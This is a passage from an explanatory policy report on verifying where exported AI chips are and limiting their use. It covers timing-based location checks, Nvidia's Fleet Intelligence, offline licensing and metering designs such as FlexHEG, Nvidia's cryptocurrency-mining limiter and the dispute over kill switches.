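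Even then, the signed total would cover only the machines that ran the program. A developer could report one training run accurately and carry out another on chips it never mentioned. Attestation also cannot show why a chip fails to respond. If Megaspeed's 50,000 uncounted GPUs had all supported attestation and none had responded, Nvidia would still not have known whether they were in storage, switched off or in China.

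## Checking where chips are after they are sold

Attestation lets a distant verifier identify the chip that replied, but not the country it is in. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where it is supposed to be. Most current proposals do this by timing the chip's reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second cannot be thousands of kilometres away.

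### How a reply time limits distance

A timing check needs a landmark, which is a server whose location the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. As in attestation, the new number keeps the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer closer to the landmark.

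The distance d between the landmark and the chip then has an upper limit:

d ≤ v(t − p) / 2

Here t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, p is the time the chip takes to sign, and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, about 310 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The chip's reply arrives 6 milliseconds after the landmark sends its request. Signing took 1 millisecond, which leaves 5 for the signal to travel there and back. Light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 300 × 5 / 2 = 750 kilometres away. In glass fibre, light covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 500 kilometres. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, well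 beyond both limits, so the chip cannot be in China.

The chip could still be in Singapore or Indonesia, because parts of both lie within 500 kilometres of the landmark. A second landmark narrows the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur measures a round trip of 1.5 milliseconds after subtracting the signing time, the chip is within 150 kilometres of that city, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. This excludes Singapore and nearly all of Indonesia.

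An owner can delay a reply but cannot make a distant chip look near, because sending the reply through a virtual private network or another computer only lengthens the journey. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. If the reply in the example took 41 milliseconds, the limit at the full speed of light would be 6,000 kilometres, and the chip might be in Beijing, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection. An honest owner has to provide a connection good enough for quick replies, and the verifier investigates any chip that never sends one.

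The verifier also has to choose p and v carefully. If it subtracts 1 millisecond for signing but a smuggler makes the chip sign in half that time, the chip could be 50 kilometres further away than the formula allows at fibre speed. The safe value of p is the shortest time the chip could take to sign, or zero. Fibre speed is a safe value of v only if the signal travels through ordinary fibre, because radio signals cross open air at nearly the full speed of light. Using the full speed of light gives a wider circle, but the chip must be inside it whatever cable or radio link the smuggler uses.

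### From one measurement to a working network

Internet messages take indirect routes and wait at busy junctions, so they usually cover much less distance per millisecond than the speed of light in fibre would allow. A practical system can account for this to narrow the area where a chip could be. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, made the case for timing checks. A technical follow-up with the same title describes how to run them.

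The landmarks first measure how long messages between them take. The distances between landmarks are known, so distance can be plotted against delay and a curve drawn above about 95 per cent of the measurements. For any delay, the curve gives a maximum distance that is usually much shorter than the physical limit.

This extra precision gives smugglers a way to cheat. They could avoid the usual detours and queues by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries only the customer's own traffic. If the curve is based on messages covering 100 kilometres per millisecond, a round trip of 10 milliseconds would place a chip within 500 kilometres, but over a direct fibre link the chip could be 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS acknowledges this weakness. According to the follow-up, however, such links are expensive, need specialised knowledge and may show up when the verifier traces the route the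 messages took. A verifier that only wants to rule out China can also go back to the physical limit. In the Singapore example, no cable could carry a reply from a chip in Hainan in 6 milliseconds.

Each landmark sends the chip about 20 messages in a row and uses only the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow messages. The landmarks then combine their distance limits into a region where the chip probably is. The design still works if hackers control a few landmarks, because most landmarks are still uncompromised.

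Most accelerators cannot handle internet connections themselves, so the server's main processor passes messages between the landmark and the accelerator. The main processor must not be able to read or copy the accelerator's private key. Otherwise, the owner could put the key on a cheap server in Malaysia and use that server to reply to the landmark while the accelerator is in China.

The follow-up cites tests that located computers to within 100 kilometres in Europe, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500, and about as precisely in the United States, using 450 landmarks. This is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but may not be enough near a border. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a signal in fibre could cross it and return in 1.3 milliseconds. The follow-up therefore recommends placing landmarks more densely near restricted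 countries. It also warns that internet providers in countries with less developed networks sometimes route domestic traffic through another country, which can make a chip seem far away even when it is where it should be.

### Satellites, inspectors and inventory software

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing. A receiver calculates its own position from the signals of several satellites and reports the result, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the receiver. Equipment for faking GPS signals costs about $200, according to IAPS. Satellite signals are also too weak to reach most chips inside a data centre, so the operator would have to install an antenna and connect it to the servers. Europe's Galileo satellites send authenticated signals that are harder to fake, and the follow-up suggests using them to supplement timing checks near borders.

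Other systems estimate a chip's position from nearby mobile-phone masts and Wi-Fi routers, or from the computer's internet address. These are precise in cities, but an owner can manipulate the information they rely on. IAPS considers these methods and satellite positioning adequate for a company that fears being caught cheating, but not for one with a strong reason to cheat anyway.

Inspectors can physically check the chips, but each visit requires staff, travel money and permission to enter. Inventory software is much cheaper because it uses records the operator already keeps, but an operator willing to divert chips is probably also willing to falsify those records.

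| Method | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 metres | Easy to fake and unreliable indoors |
| Phone masts and Wi-Fi | About 50 to 500 metres in cities | Needs an antenna, and the owner can manipulate it |
| Reply time | About 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Imprecise, and needs a network of landmarks |
| Physical inspection | Exact | Covers only the day of the visit |
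| Inventory software | Exact if the records are honest | Depends on the owner's own records |

The ranges for the first three methods are IAPS's estimates.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Besides the methods in the table, they considered inspections by post and by video.

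Only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that the other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Security matters most because the people most likely to fake a location are the ones the system is meant to catch.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. In every scenario, timing checks found at least as many as physical inspections. This ranking holds across the range of numbers that CSET varied, but it could still be wrong if the scenarios share a mistaken assumption. It is plausible because a landmark can check another thousand chips at almost no extra cost, while inspectors have to travel to them. In a separate cost analysis, CSET found that the best combination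 was a timing system with a small number of inspections to follow up its leads.

CSET supports timing checks with reservations. It expects them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, and it calls their cost "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. CSET also believes the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

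Timing checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. An operator could move chips to a secret building across town without changing their reply times much. Such a move matters less for export controls than a move to China, but it could hide a transfer to a buyer barred from having the chips.

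A timing check also cannot show who is using a chip, so it does not help enforce the limits on remote rental that the US introduced in November 2026.

### Who should run the checks

CSET recommends that one organisation know where each chip is supposed to be and report when it is elsewhere. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. The alternative is to make each seller or owner responsible for its own chips. Suppose a system maker sells a server to a distributor, the distributor sells it to a cloud company, and the cloud company resells it two years later. If each owner reports only while it holds the server, nobody tracks the chips inside once one of them sells it to a buyer who does not report. With a central record, the organisation can still see that the chips are missing, no matter how many times they have changed hands.

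Such a record would also help when chips move for legitimate reasons. An operator that sends a faulty server abroad for repair could register the move beforehand, so that investigators do not mistake it for smuggling. IAPS likewise favours combining timing checks with a central registry of each chip's identifier, buyer and declared location.

CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. If a vendor ran them, it would have to report its own customers, and each report could cost it sales and raise questions about its earlier checks. Nvidia would have faced this conflict over Megaspeed. A third party would still depend on the vendor for the chips' certificates and any new firmware the chips needed.

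CSET suggests letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria at first. After a period of testing, BIS could require the best one. Waiting would avoid writing a rule around a system that few people have tried at scale. But an operator with something to hide would choose the method it found easiest to cheat, so BIS would have to apply the security criterion strictly from the start.

### What it would cost

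IAPS estimated in 2024 that a purely software-based timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes a much higher estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only about 13 servers for three years.

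The two figures are consistent if they describe systems of different sizes. IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is outside a restricted country and finding a chip anywhere in the world. A few landmarks near the main export destinations are enough to show that a chip is outside a restricted country, as in the Singapore example. Finding a chip anywhere, or confirming that it is near its declared site, takes a dense network of landmarks. Renting time on existing cloud servers would also be cheaper than installing new ones. Transformer reports that a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used Google Cloud servers.

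CSET's description of the cost as "non-trivial" is therefore safer than IAPS's figure of a million dollars for a system that monitors exports worldwide. Somebody also has to maintain the registry, help operators connect their chips and investigate suspicious results. Investigations are probably the largest expense, because each may require a visit to another country.

Even the higher figure for landmarks, $12.5 million, would buy fewer than 400 GPUs at the price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 each. Preventing the diversion of one large cluster would protect hardware worth far more than the landmarks cost to run. The main financial questions are therefore who would pay for the investigations and whether vendors would lose foreign customers who object to the checks.

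### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a system, Fleet Intelligence, for checking the location of some of its chips. The service also monitors the use and condition of GPUs through a program on each server. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing large groups of GPUs.

NVIDIA has since made the service less optional. In early November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The requirement for all neoclouds outside the United States followed on 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate. NVIDIA said it would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

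Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the service covers roughly 1 per cent of them, or less once 2026 sales are included. Many of the others belong to American cloud companies that the requirement does not affect. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses.

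According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, Fleet Intelligence combines data from the servers with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. This differs somewhat from the IAPS and CSET proposals because it also relies on information collected by software on the operator's own machines. An operator with full control of a server can try to alter what that software reports. The delays are strong evidence only if Nvidia times a signed reply from the GPU itself. If it times only the server's connection, the result shows where the server is, but the GPU supposedly inside it could be somewhere else.

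Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation on older Hopper chips such as the H100, so it has no signed proof of which of those GPUs it is monitoring. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s. The hardware can produce the signatures, so Nvidia could probably extend the service to Hopper. Hopper chips still matter because smugglers moved many of them before Blackwell became common.

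Nvidia's new requirement also applies only to neoclouds. It would have covered Megaspeed, but other kinds of company can divert chips too. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg investigation into more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The requirement would not cover a similar buyer.

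For the companies it does cover, Fleet Intelligence would let Nvidia compare the GPUs a customer has bought with those it has working every day, without sending inspectors. In his written testimony, Huang said the service helps detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

### False alarms and silent chips

A large system will produce many false alarms even if each check is very reliable. If a verifier checks a million chips every day and one check in a thousand fails because of a temporary network problem, it will raise 1,000 false alarms a day, far more than BIS could investigate. If the verifier instead waits until a chip fails three checks in a row, and the failures are independent, it will raise a false alarm about once every three years.

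One damaged cable can slow every chip in a building for a week, so real failures are not independent. But such faults are easy to recognise because all the chips slow down at once and the internet provider can confirm the cause. The follow-up recommends comparing measurements over hours or days, tracing the route the messages take and consulting internet providers before opening an investigation. These precautions protect honest operators but give smugglers a few extra days to move the chips.

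Smugglers are unlikely to let their chips reply at all. A developer in China can train a model on a cluster with no internet connection, so no landmark could reach it. The system would show only that some chips had stopped replying. IAPS suggests treating such chips as suspicious, and their number helps to distinguish smuggling from ordinary faults. A few dozen missing from a large data centre are probably faulty, but 5,000 that stop replying a month after delivery would justify an inspection.

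Some honest operators, such as military laboratories and companies with valuable secrets, also keep their chips offline, in air-gapped data centres with no connection to outside networks. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund supports the bill in Congress that would require location verification. In a companion piece to *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the bill, the group proposes regular on-site audits for air-gapped sites. Audits are reasonable if there are few such sites. If any operator could claim an exemption from location verification, smugglers would claim it too, and inspectors would again have to do most of the checking. A regulator could limit this by requiring operators to apply for an exemption before they receive the chips.

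### Stolen keys and determined cheats

Someone who copied a chip's private key could put it on a server in Malaysia and have that server answer for the chip while the chip itself was in China. The timing would be correct and the signature valid, so a landmark could not detect the fraud. Preventing this depends on keeping the key inside the accelerator.

The TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from Intel processors, which shows that attackers can sometimes get keys out of protected hardware. It targeted the server's main processor, not the GPU, so it would not defeat a timing system in which the GPU signs every reply. A system that relied on a protected program on the main processor to sign or vouch for the replies would be more vulnerable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* recommends running timing checks inside existing confidential computing environments,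 so how vulnerable its proposal is to such an attack depends on which processor signs or vouches for the replies.

The Foundation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof circuits would be, but argues that they would still deter smugglers, who would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips to run a large data centre. This argument is convincing if smugglers have to open each GPU to extract its key. It would fail if somebody found a flaw in Nvidia's firmware that let software extract the keys, because the same program could then copy thousands of them. Nvidia would have to fix the flaw, and owners would have to install the new firmware.

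IAPS concludes that a timing system with a registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state groups. The exception for states is important because the Chinese state may well want the chips. But most known smuggling has involved brokers and front companies seeking a profit, and even moderately higher costs and risks could deter some of them.

### Privacy and the trust of foreign customers

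A timing check reveals a chip's identity, its approximate location and whether it is connected, but not the data it processes or the program it runs. IAPS describes it as a way for owners to prove a claim about their chips, and stresses that it would not allow invasive monitoring without their cooperation. Fleet Intelligence is more intrusive than a simple timing system because it also sends Nvidia information on how heavily each GPU is working. A competitor could use such information to tell when a company was training a large model.

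Timing checks create a new connection between a data centre and the outside world. Firewalls normally block unexpected incoming messages, so operators would have to make an exception for the landmarks, which a hacker might try to exploit. An operator can reduce the risk by having its server contact the landmark first, as IAPS allows, and by letting only the timing-check program communicate through the firewall.

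Foreign buyers may still object. After the bill was introduced in 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and Nvidia responded by publicly denying that they have backdoors or kill switches. Transformer suggests that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, since both could make customers abroad distrust its products. CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill would not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that limits a chip's performance. This answers the technical concern. Some buyers might still reasonably expect a later law to add such a limit once the checks exist, though few of them can switch to Huawei at present.

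### Whether the industry thinks it can be done

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It and other industry groups had asked Congress in July 2025 for a full technical review before any legislation.

Nvidia took a different position in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they "never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

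Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account, although he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. Nvidia had offered Fleet Intelligence for almost a year when he gave the interview, and 18 days after the interview appeared, it announced that neoclouds would have to use the service. Nvidia probably wouldn't require its customers to accept location checks if it considered them infeasible.

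The association may still have a point, because a law would require more than Nvidia has done. Nvidia can check its newest chips at the sites of customers who need its goodwill, but a law would also cover other companies' chips, older hardware and owners who want to cheat. The original bill also gave the industry only 180 days to comply, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues that no redesign is necessary because Nvidia's chips already contain the key. IAPS estimated that a software system could take as little as six months. Both points apply more clearly to Nvidia's recent GPUs than to other accelerators a law might cover.

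Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects to the whole approach, arguing that it does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. The registry that CSET and IAPS favour could handle most moves for resale and repair, though these do complicate tracking. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* is more positive and describes the main tracking methods as relatively mature.

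The most defensible part of the association's complaint is that location checks are untested. The accuracy figures in the technical follow-up come from Europe and the United States, while many smuggling routes run through South-East Asia. Nvidia has collected data from 100,000 GPUs through Fleet Intelligence, but their owners joined the service and are not known to have tried to deceive it. A trial could settle much of this. BIS could place chips in known buildings in Malaysia and Singapore, pay a team to try to make them appear to be elsewhere, and publish how often the team succeeded and how many chips failed the check when nobody was faking their location.

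## Limiting what a chip will do: licences, metering and remote shutdown

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. Some researchers therefore propose building chips that track how much computing they do and slow down or stop unless the owner keeps getting permission to use them. Vendors would have to help, because only they can sign a chip's firmware or change its circuits. Nvidia opposes any mechanism that would let someone else switch off a customer's chips.

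### How offline licensing works

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner can block a remote stop command, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Offline licensing avoids this problem by making the chip stop by default. The chip runs only while it has a valid licence, a small signed file unrelated to an export licence from BIS. Disconnecting the chip only makes the licence harder to renew.

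*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into three parts. The licence grants an amount of work, a meter counts the work done, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing scheme that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update. The scheme measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. A sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

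When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the licence names this particular chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used. It then records the number, adds the licence's cycles to its allowance and begins work. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. None of this requires an internet connection. The operator of an air-gapped data centre could email a list of its chips to the issuer and carry the licences in on a storage device.

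The numbering prevents an owner from replaying an old licence only if the owner cannot erase the chip's record of used numbers. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could restore an earlier copy of its contents. Petrie suggests using eFuses, which are on-chip fuses that cannot be reset once blown. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and uses one per licence, each licence has to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number for each request and accept only a licence that contains it. The chip then needs no permanent record, but it must get a new licence every time it restarts.

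Clock cycles are easy to count, but counting them does not distinguish one kind of work from another. O'Gara and colleagues list more selective measures, such as arithmetic operations, memory traffic and traffic between chips. A chip that limited only its traffic with other chips could still run small jobs but would be of little use in a large training run. A chip can also be slowed instead of stopped. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a GPU without a licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

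Intel already sells a similar service, On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain features of its processors. This shows that a vendor can run a licensing system commercially, but it gives little evidence of how well such a system would withstand smugglers, who have much more to gain by breaking it than Intel's customers do.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already has the security features his design needs. They include secure boot and rollback protection, which prevents a return to older firmware. But both features protect the licensing system only after the owner has installed it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. That would persuade a large cloud company, but a smuggler with a working chip would keep the old firmware. Firmware licensing would therefore be most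 useful on new chips that ship with it.

### Who issues licences and what happens if the issuer fails

Petrie argues that chip vendors should probably not decide who gets a licence, because refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity. He would leave the decision to a regulator and let vendors distribute the licences from their existing servers. In the United States, BIS would be the natural choice, since it already decides who may receive the chips.

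When Nvidia's inspectors could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs, a licensing scheme would have let BIS refuse to renew the missing chips' licences until Megaspeed produced the chips. But a front company that nobody suspects could keep applying for licences and pass them on to the chips' real users, so the issuer would still need inspections or location checks to know whom to refuse. It would also need proof that owners had used their earlier licences, since they could otherwise stockpile them. Petrie proposes using attestation to provide that proof.

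Longer licences let chips keep running through longer outages at the issuer, but they also delay the shutdown of smuggled chips. If each licence lasts 30 days and owners renew when 15 days remain, the issuer could be offline for two weeks without stopping any chips. However, a smuggled chip could run for another 15 to 45 days after the issuer decided to cut it off.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design in which a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data centre that lost both its power and its connection to the issuer could not restart its chips, however long their last licences were meant to run. Petrie suggests sending new licences by emergency satellite link or carrying them in by hand. If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing key, the chips would stop permanently, so he also recommends keeping encrypted backups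 of the key in several places.

### Three ways to count a chip's work

Ansari (2026) classifies 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, from cloud billing records to off-switches, and rates how close each is to practical use. Ansari also compares three designs for metering.

The first is Petrie's 2025 design, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data to the left or right. It generates its own random number, checks the licence sent in reply and keeps its own allowance. If the allowance runs out, the function stops working and the chip's calculations fail. An attacker therefore has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

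Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates to check signatures, or roughly 40,000 transistors in all. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the overhead is:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits for this. But even if such protection tripled the size of every block, the blocks would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip. Space is probably a smaller obstacle than the extra design work and the risk that a faulty block ruins an expensive chip.

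The second design is FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency. It adds a "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world, which can inspect the data and instructions passing in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If anyone tries to open it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing fuses. The designers kept this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

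A guarantee processor can check much more than a security block can. It could, for example, allow small jobs but require a licence for a training run above a certain size. It is also easier to protect because all the defences are in one place, but an attacker who defeats it controls the whole accelerator. Nobody has yet published how much the processor would slow the accelerator's traffic.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found four devices on sale with the highest US certification for resisting tampering. No one has publicly broken any of them, although researchers have broken an older IBM model. These devices protect cryptographic processors, and an enclosure for an AI accelerator would have to let out far more heat.

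The third design uses the performance counters already inside accelerators. The H100 counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, mainly to help engineers find out why a program is slow. A vendor could set a maximum for these counts based on the owner's licence.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of security blocks | An attacker has to defeat most of them on every chip | Little room for defences in each block |
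| One guarded processor (FlexHEG) | Can check detailed claims and is easier to protect | A single point of failure |
| Existing performance counters | Cheap, because the circuits already exist | Designed for debugging, so easier to tamper with |

Ansari recommends the counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and FlexHEG for agreements between states. The protection a meter needs depends on the attacker. A company trying to avoid fees will mostly look for software bugs. A well-funded criminal group might time a brief voltage change to make a signature check pass when it should fail. A state can edit individual circuits with a focused beam of ions, but this is too slow for thousands of chips. To disable half of Petrie's blocks on 10,000 chips, the state would have to alter 50 million blocks.

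A state could more easily get someone to insert a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip. A stolen licence key would also defeat all the blocks that accept it. Petrie suggests giving each chip several kinds of block with different cryptography, so that one broken method does not unlock everything. Ansari concludes that a meter used to verify a treaty can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as with nuclear inspections.

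### From usage records to claims about a training run

A large training run uses thousands of chips, so a meter on one chip cannot show how much computation went into the model. In the FlexHEG design, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every result it passes on, stating how much computation went into that result. An auditor, or another guarantee processor, can trace the receipts back from the finished model to the random numbers at the start of training and add up the computation.

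Adding up the receipts must not count the same work twice. Suppose one chip uses three units of computation, another uses two, and a third uses one more to combine their results, for a total of six. If all three chips then build on the combined result, each new receipt includes those six units, and simply adding the receipts would count them three times. The receipts therefore have to record where each part of the total came from. The guarantee processors can keep these details private and sign only the conclusion, for example that training took fewer than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

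Receipts can also help to show that a developer did not carry out a large training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 16-bit operations in a month. If signed receipts show that 80 per cent of that capacity went to other work, the remaining 5 × 10^24 is too little for a training run above the EU threshold. But a developer could reach the threshold by combining the unexplained capacity of two months or two data centres, so an auditor would need to add up the unexplained capacity across all of the developer's sites over a long period.

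Auditors can also check a developer's records without special chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes rerunning parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. The United States and China would have difficulty finding such a data centre. Mathematical proofs could in theory replace the trusted data centre, but they still require far too much computing power for AI, according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

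Like attestation, all these methods cover only known chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a permitted training run on monitored chips. A low total can also be misleading, because a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one below the threshold. The smaller model's receipts would be accurate but leave out most of the computation behind its abilities, unless they also covered how its training data was made.

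Existing prototypes cover only parts of such a system. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses confidential computing to sign records of the code and data used in training.

Power use and other signals from outside the chip can also show what kind of work it is doing. According to Ansari, programs that analyse such signals have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But no one has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work.

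### How close these mechanisms are to use

Ansari rates on-chip metering, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. The power-measuring device does not change this, because it cannot produce receipts for a training run or enforce a limit. Ansari gives a lower rating, "speculative", to systems that need several parties to approve a training run.

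| Approach | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing through firmware | 3 months for a first version, 6 for a more robust one | Petrie |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time to replace older chips | Petrie and Aarne |
| Metering built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Earlier research cited by Ansari |

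If vendors began work on built-in metering at the end of 2026, it would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Most of the delay comes from developers replacing their existing chips gradually. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that a chip generation remains useful for leading AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but by their own estimates, built-in versions can no longer meet that date.

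*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that getting such mechanisms adopted is a bigger obstacle than making them work. This is plausible for firmware licensing, which Nvidia could probably build within a year. It is less convincing for FlexHEG, because nobody has shown that an enclosure can both cool an AI accelerator and keep out a determined state.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

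Nvidia has already tried to limit what owners do with its chips. In February 2021, it launched a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, that was supposed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to make the limit hard to remove. A month later, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed it.

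Nvidia strengthened the limiter and added it to more cards, but programmers kept finding ways around it. By August 2021, one mining program ran the newer cards at about 70 per cent of their full mining speed, and by May 2022 another ran most of them at full speed. Ethereum ended mining that September, which left the limiter with little purpose.

The limiter had to recognise mining, so programmers could defeat it by making mining look like other work. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler because it counts all work, whatever the kind. A vendor that wanted to restrict only AI training would face the same problem as the mining limiter. Licensing would still be vulnerable to mistakes like the test driver, because one signed release without the limit could unlock every chip that accepts it. The incentive to break the limit could also be stronger, because a developer could gain far more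 from an unlocked AI cluster than the few dollars a day that miners stood to gain from each card.

### The dispute over kill switches

The 2025 congressional bill to require location checks did not call for kill switches, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. But on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, the company's chip for Chinese data centres. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

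The regulator cited the American proposals and claimed that unnamed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. This is weak evidence that the H20 had such functions, because researchers had argued only that Nvidia could add them to its chips. Ansari's later assessment also contradicts the claim that remote shutdown was mature.

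Nvidia denied the next day that its products had backdoors for remote access or control, as Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. A few days later, it published a longer statement that also rejected the American proposals. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had still sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China may also have wanted to help Huawei, so security may not have been the main reason.

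In its statement, NVIDIA called kill switches "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It said phone features such as remote wiping were different because they are optional and the user controls them. It also cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the project failed. The best-known flaw let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, so Clipper also shows that owners may get around a control built into their hardware.

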